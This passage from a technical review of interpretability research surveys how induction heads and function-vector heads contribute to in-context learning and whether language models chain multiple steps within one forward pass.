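| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples: InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples: Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
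| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples: InternLM2 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Crosbie and Shutova also used standard language tasks, on which a model can do fairly well without any examples. They therefore measured the benefit of examples as the accuracy with ten examples minus the accuracy with none. In Llama, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task of recognizing subjective sentences, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, which means the examples made the model slightly worse. Hate-speech detection was an exception, as removing induction heads from Llama did no more harm there than removing random ones.

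### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads and reached a different conclusion. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers extract it by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts for the task. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

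To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on the unshuffled prompts. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing heads by their induction score alone can therefore also remove heads that carry information about the task.

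Yin and Steinhardt removed 1–20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial harm.

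This comparison isolates the contribution of each type of head. It could understate the role of induction, because the spared heads include any that perform both functions. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that some but not all of the heads that carry function vectors in GPT-J also show the induction pattern on random sequences.

The choice of tasks probably also explains part of the disagreement. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the right answer is a label that appears in the examples, so a head can copy it. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks come from the original work on function vectors. That work includes tasks like forming plurals and past tenses, where the model usually has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt.

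### Predicting ordinary text

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which is the score that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* used. On this measure the order was reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects became closer as models grew. The score is therefore a poor guide to few-shot learning.

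The score is also an incomplete guide to the loss on ordinary text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) removed 9% of the heads from a conventional 3-billion-parameter model and measured the rise in loss at each position. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions, so the increase largely cancelled out in the score, which subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another. Removing induction heads raised the loss more as the context grew longer, so it affected the score more. Removing function-vector heads still raised the loss itself more throughout the 4,096-token context.

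The result depended on how the model gained its depth. Kapl and colleagues also trained a depth-grown model and a looped model, which runs the same block of layers twice. In both, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens. Of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model, 10 descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. Growing a model can multiply its early induction heads and make it depend on them more.

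The looped model also shows that a larger drop in loss over the context doesn't imply better predictions. Its loss fell more after the 50th token than the conventional model's did, but was still higher at the end of the text.

### Training a model not to copy

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model needs induction heads to develop other abilities, which removing heads from a finished model can't show. The researchers trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left out the loss on every token that completed a pair already seen in the context. If "Mrs Dursley" had occurred before, that model wasn't trained to predict "Dursley" after a later "Mrs".

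This excluded 31.7% of the tokens, which is also the most that literal induction from a single matching token could predict correctly. The actual contribution must be smaller, because a model can predict many common pairs without using an earlier occurrence.

The change strongly suppressed copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model completed repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A control model that left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% on the induction pattern at least once during training, compared with only one head in the altered model. The altered model also didn't show the sudden rise in the in-context learning score.

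Few-shot learning largely survived. Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks in which the model has to generate an answer instead of finding it in the prompt, with five examples each. Because some tasks have few possible answers, the right one could still appear in an example by chance, so they also tested prompts in which it never did:

| Prompts | Ordinary model | Model trained not to copy |
|---|---|---|
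| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

During training, the altered model became less likely to repeat natural text. This could explain its lead in the second row even if it didn't understand the tasks better, because avoiding words from the examples helps when none of them is the right answer.

Although the averages in the first row are similar, the altered model did much worse on three sentence-level tasks, with an accuracy of 9.4% compared with 39.2% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy dropped to 4.7% when the right answer was missing from the examples, so much of its success seems to have come from copying. This fits Crosbie and Shutova's finding that induction heads matter a great deal when the answer is a label in the prompt.

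The altered model was much worse at predicting text in general. After 5,000 steps its loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the control. The gap of about 1.1 nats overstates what induction heads contribute, because six of the ten heads in the altered model that most strongly showed the induction pattern lowered the probability of the right token.

### Main engine, stepping stone or one mechanism among several?

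The case that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning is strongest for small attention-only models and for literal copying. For larger models, the case depends partly on what counts as induction. Feucht and colleagues describe concept induction heads, which also copy from the context, but copy meanings and attend to different tokens than token induction heads do. If these heads count, induction is a much broader mechanism, and removing token induction heads tests only part of it. According to *In-Context Algebra* (2025), it is unclear whether all learning from context is a kind of "fuzzy copying" or whether models also develop other kinds of strategies.

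Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may instead be an early stage in the development of function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. The researchers saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with other functions, but removing those with low induction scores still substantially harmed performance.

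Şahin and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that models need the usual burst of induction heads before they can form function-vector heads and learn few-shot tasks. The model trained not to copy still formed function-vector heads, and it learned the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. But the training did not eliminate induction entirely, and the small amount that remained could have helped.

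Other evidence favours several mechanisms that develop at different times. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which copying gives the wrong answer. The prompt defines "or" as the ending for big, "um" for one and "nak" for many, and attaches these endings to invented words. It gives "zud-or-um" as the form for one big "zud" and asks for the form for many big "wugs". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", which combines the definitions, but copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

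Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the definitions. OLMo-2-7B could not write the correct form without a list of options until it had trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, hundreds of times more than the phase change takes.

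Yang and colleagues then tried to suppress copying in a model with 360 million parameters by training it further with a penalty on ten heads that favoured the copied answer. By the end, those heads hardly attended to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the correct form. Suppressing copying did not reveal a working ability to combine definitions, so the model would have had to learn that separately.

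### Testing the head and testing the link

Removing an induction head disables everything it does, including copying that doesn't depend on an earlier head. In a narrower test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. In the task with alternating letters, they blocked attention only to labels and separators. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% after removing the heads. The heads evidently work mainly through this attention pattern, but the experiment doesn't show what produces it.

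Induction in a standard transformer needs a head in an earlier layer, so a head's high score on repeated random text is indirect evidence of composition. However, if every repeat is the same length, a head could also score well by always attending a fixed distance back.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the earlier step by removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and measuring how often they completed a synthetic induction task:

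| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The drops are in the expected direction, but the models rarely succeeded even with no heads removed, and removing random heads did nearly as much damage in OLMoE. The experiment also removed whole heads, not just their connection to the induction heads.

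Şahin and colleagues instead added information about previous tokens, by taking the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserting it into an untrained version of the same model. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This information can therefore produce a weak induction pattern by itself, but the experiment does not measure how much a trained model's predictions depend on it. Changing the keys at "Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku tested that dependence more directly, though only for one prompt.

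## Do language models chain more steps when a question needs them?

Induction takes two heads in series no matter how long the text is, but some questions need more steps as they combine more facts. "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question. The first fact leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, an intermediate answer that the question doesn't name. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "John Lennon" and then read it back. If it has to answer immediately, both steps must fit into one forward pass, so the network's depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence.

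### The order of the lookups

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* why it matters where a model stores facts. Earlier research suggests that a model keeps each fact mostly in the MLP layers of a few neighbouring blocks. If the fact linking "Imagine" to Lennon is in block 10 and the fact about Lennon's spouse is in block 20, the model can look up one after the other. If the positions are reversed, the model identifies Lennon only in block 20, after the signal has passed the fact about his spouse in block 10.

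If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, so order alone should not push accuracy below about 50%. A model may also store some facts in more than one place, which would make the right order more likely. A looped model can avoid the ordering problem because each further pass through its layers reaches every fact again.

### Do harder questions use deeper layers?

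If models work through the hops one after another, questions with more hops should rely more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score based on their layer-skipping experiments. They measured how much skipping each layer affected the computation at later tokens, and used these effects as weights in an average of the layer numbers:

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

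Here e₁ is the effect of the first layer and L is the number of layers. They computed the score on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with up to four hops each, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty. The score did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty.

They also examined individual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the residual stream with an uninformative average, at one token and layer at a time, to find the layer up to which the model still needs the information at each token. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model, and the later steps of the calculation did not use deeper layers than the earlier steps did. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, although the second half of the model again contributed little.

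This is evidence that the model does not move its work to deeper layers for harder questions. But the depth score is a weighted average, so it could easily miss a short chain. Suppose the first 40 of 80 layers matter equally, which gives a score of 20.5. If an extra hop adds a lookup in layer 30 with 1% of the combined effect of those 40 layers, the score rises by less than 0.1. With only 20 random examples per level, the test could not detect such a change.

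The architecture doesn't prevent models from using deeper layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, and all of these models did so in the few examples the researchers examined. A Llama model they fine-tuned (trained further) on the same kind of problem mostly did not. They suggest that fine-tuning may be too weak to change how a model learned to use its layers in its original training.

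### Combining facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues tested two-hop reasoning with invented facts, so the models could not have seen the answers before. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. The models then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

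There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so the models could learn the procedure. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts. They recalled these facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but when they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could measure the loss in two of the models, and it was nearly the same on the right answers as on answers shuffled between questions.

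The order in which the layers store the facts does not explain this failure. Balesni and colleagues trained only Llama's early layers on the first facts and only its later layers on the second facts, but accuracy without written reasoning did not improve. They also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in block 10 of 32. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

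Llama did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. A shared document is weaker evidence of a chain, because the model could learn to associate the subject of the question directly with the answer. A stronger test paired an invented first fact with a real second one. The researchers taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. Llama could not have memorised the answer, because the person was fictional. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

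Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents the bridge entity in a form suited to output rather than to another lookup. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay", but the second lookup needs "Hay" as an input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also points to the second lookup as the main difficulty. Its models generalized well when the second hop resembled those in their training data, but failed when it did not, even though they knew both facts. This fits the Scala experiment, in which the second fact came from the model's original training.

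More training can produce longer chains, but the amount of data required grows rapidly. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops. The models learned to answer without writing out their reasoning, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Introducing the material in stages reduced the amount of data needed but did not remove the problem.

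In k-hop induction, the number of layers only needs to grow logarithmically with the number of hops, because all the links are in the text and the model can process them in parallel at different positions. When the facts are in the weights, the model usually can't look up Lennon's spouse until it has found Lennon, so the number of layers may have to grow linearly. That would be compatible with the flat depth scores in Llama, since four lookups might occupy only a small part of an 80-layer model.

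### Newer models answer more of these questions

Models do much better on facts from their original training, but then it is harder to rule out memorised answers. One dataset addresses this by excluding questions whose first entity and final answer might have appeared together in the training data, and those that models could guess. On this dataset, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A single score for two-hop reasoning can therefore depend heavily on the kinds of facts in the test.

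In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported results for newer models answering questions about real facts without written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle still longer questions. An informal test compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts and confirmed that neither model used any reasoning tokens. In one group of prompts, the model had to find the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions described Belgrade indirectly, which added more steps:

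| How the question identified Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The percentages measure how consistently each model answered a single question over 20 or 50 attempts, not how many different questions it could answer. Because the tester invented the questions, Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It could still have skipped some steps, for example by associating Einstein's birthplace directly with the Danube.

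Initial results on competition mathematics suggested that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve problems that take people about 30 minutes, compared with 2–3 minutes for earlier models. Yet it was unreliable on some multi-hop questions that a person who knew the facts could probably answer in under two minutes. Astra is a looped model, so it may get several chances to retrieve each fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence, not to looping, but comparing two models that differ in many ways cannot show which explanation is right.

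### Right answers without a chain

A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in several ways. It could find Texas first and then its capital, Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas, "capital" and Austin. Or it could do two lookups in parallel, with "capital" raising the logits of all the state capitals and "Dallas" raising those of places in Texas. Austin would then have the highest logit because both lookups raised it, even though neither used the other's result.

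In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) used the logit lens to look for traces of the intermediate answer in the residual stream. They tested models on two-step tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word and translating it into Spanish, or giving the year a film's director was born. They included only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it also got each step right separately.

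For almost every word in the translation task, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 3B before the Spanish answer did. For almost every film, the model gave the director's birth year without any visible trace of the director. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared, so models could succeed either way. The intermediate answer tended to be absent when adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding nearly produced the final answer. A missing trace could mean that the model stores the director in a form the logit lens can't read, but a second decoding method and experiments that altered the model's activations gave similar results.

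Models often fail to answer by either route even when they know the separate facts. In the same study, Llama 3 3B failed on 20–100% of the questions for which it knew each step, depending on the task. On a sample of four tasks, this failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion.

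If a model chains steps, its intermediate answers should also appear in order across its layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. They copied the residual stream from one token and layer into a separate prompt and checked which entity the model then named. The table gives the earliest layer of Llama 3 8B, on average, at which they could decode each of the first bridge entity and the final answer. They looked for the bridge entity at the subject, the entity the question starts from, and for the answer at the question's last token.

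| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the answers appear in the order a chain would produce, but on four-hop questions the final answer appears before the first intermediate one, which a strict chain cannot explain. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later attention layers select among them. In their interventions, this early recall influenced the answer more in the weaker model and on questions with more hops.

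The evidence for a complete reversal comes mainly from Llama. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the first bridge entity in four-hop questions appeared at layer 5.4 on average, and the final answer appeared later, at layer 9.5. An early answer could also be a guess that the model later confirms by working through the steps. Decoding shows only that information is present, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

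### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered the Dallas question. They first approximated the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce MLP outputs using features that are easier to interpret. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly these features influence one another and the answer on one prompt.

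The graph linked features for Dallas to features for Texas. Features for Texas and for "capital" fed features that promote the answer "Austin". This suggested a two-step chain, which the researchers tested in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged.

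The most informative test replaced only the intermediate answer. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same question about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce.

The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer that bypassed the chain. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use the intermediate state, but doesn't measure how much of the normal answer depends on it. Some of the other swaps, where the new features didn't represent a US state, needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also present their examples as successes, and their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

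### How long are the paths in an attribution graph?

Attribution graphs offer another way to measure path length, with features as the unit. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) counted the links from a token's embedding to the output and weighted each path by its influence. A path through one feature has two links, and each additional feature adds one.

The average path length depended on the type of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder has separate features for each MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. For the same 18-layer model, the average path had 3.7 links with per-layer features and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

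Much of the difference in path length comes from features that repeat across layers. In the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them with features in the first layer. If the later features only strengthen the same signal, the model is not performing seven separate steps, and the shorter path describes it better.

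But a cross-layer transcoder can also remove real steps. Other researchers demonstrated this with a small network that they built by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer compared the inputs in each pair, and the second combined the two results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a direct table from the inputs to the answer, although the network itself needed both layers. Training favours such tables because it penalizes active features, and an early feature can write to later layers at little extra cost.

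The same researchers found signs of this effect in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In graphs with cross-layer features, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers. In graphs with per-layer features, the influence was spread fairly evenly across the layers. No one knows the correct circuit, so the result does not establish how many real steps the cross-layer graphs left out.

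Neither average counts attention heads. A link between two features can pass through several heads, and the graph adds these routes together. The method also freezes the attention patterns, so it leaves out Q- and K-composition. So an average of 2.3 links is not evidence that most paths pass through only two or three layers or heads.

### A longer chain in a four-layer model

Some circuits do chain more heads than induction when the text requires more steps. Researchers found one in a small attention-only model with four layers, which had learned to complete Python docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write below the first line of a function. A function might start with

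`def port(self, load, size, files, last)`

The function's docstring describes each argument on its own line, starting with ":param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the model should predict "files" next. It did so in about 75% of randomly generated examples. To prevent it from just counting lines, the researchers added more arguments to the definition. The model still chose the right name 56% of the time.

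An ordinary induction head could find the earlier "size", but the token after it is a comma, not "files". The model gets past the comma with an additional head (again, the first number is the layer, counted from zero):

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it.
2. Head 2.0 copies this information from the comma to "files".
3. At the last "param", head 1.4 also acts as an induction head. It finds "size" after the previous "param" and copies it.
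4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the "size" at the last "param" with the "size" label at "files", attend to "files" and copy it.

The label reaches the last heads' keys through head 1.4 and then head 2.0. Their queries get information from head 1.4, which seems to rely on a previous-token head, 0.2, when it acts as an induction head. Each branch therefore has three heads in series, counting the last head.

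To find the circuit, the researchers replaced argument names with random words and inserted the resulting activations into the original run. As they did this at later layers, the position where "size" mattered shifted from the word itself to the comma and then to "files", which is causal evidence for each shift. The link from head 0.2 is less certain, and the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

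The task does not require four layers. The researchers chose it because a similar three-layer model could not do it, but three-layer models with MLP layers could. The circuit also follows a fixed pattern that the model learned for this kind of text, so it shows that training can produce a longer chain for a longer task, but not that a model adds steps when a particular question needs them.

### Replacing the intermediate answer

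To test whether a model adds steps, researchers would have to replace each bridge entity in questions with two, three and four hops. If the model uses a chain, replacing a bridge entity before the next lookup should change every later entity to match, including the answer. Replacing it after that lookup should have little effect. A separate test would remove the bridge entity without replacing it. If the model still answers correctly, it must have another route to the answer.

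The experiment also needs a control, because replacing part of a model's state can disrupt the model in other ways. For the control, the replacement could come from a different question that reaches the same bridge entity. If only the entity matters, the answer should stay the same.

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports an experiment on a looped model, which runs the same layers repeatedly, answering ten-hop questions. The researchers interrupted the model between passes through its layers, replaced the representation of the entity it had reached and let it continue. When the replacement represented a different entity, the later entities and the final answer tended to change accordingly. When it came from a question that had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, and in more than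 98% when the researchers replaced the whole state at that point. This is strong causal evidence that the model reuses intermediate answers over a long chain, although ordinary transformers do not repeat their layers in this way.
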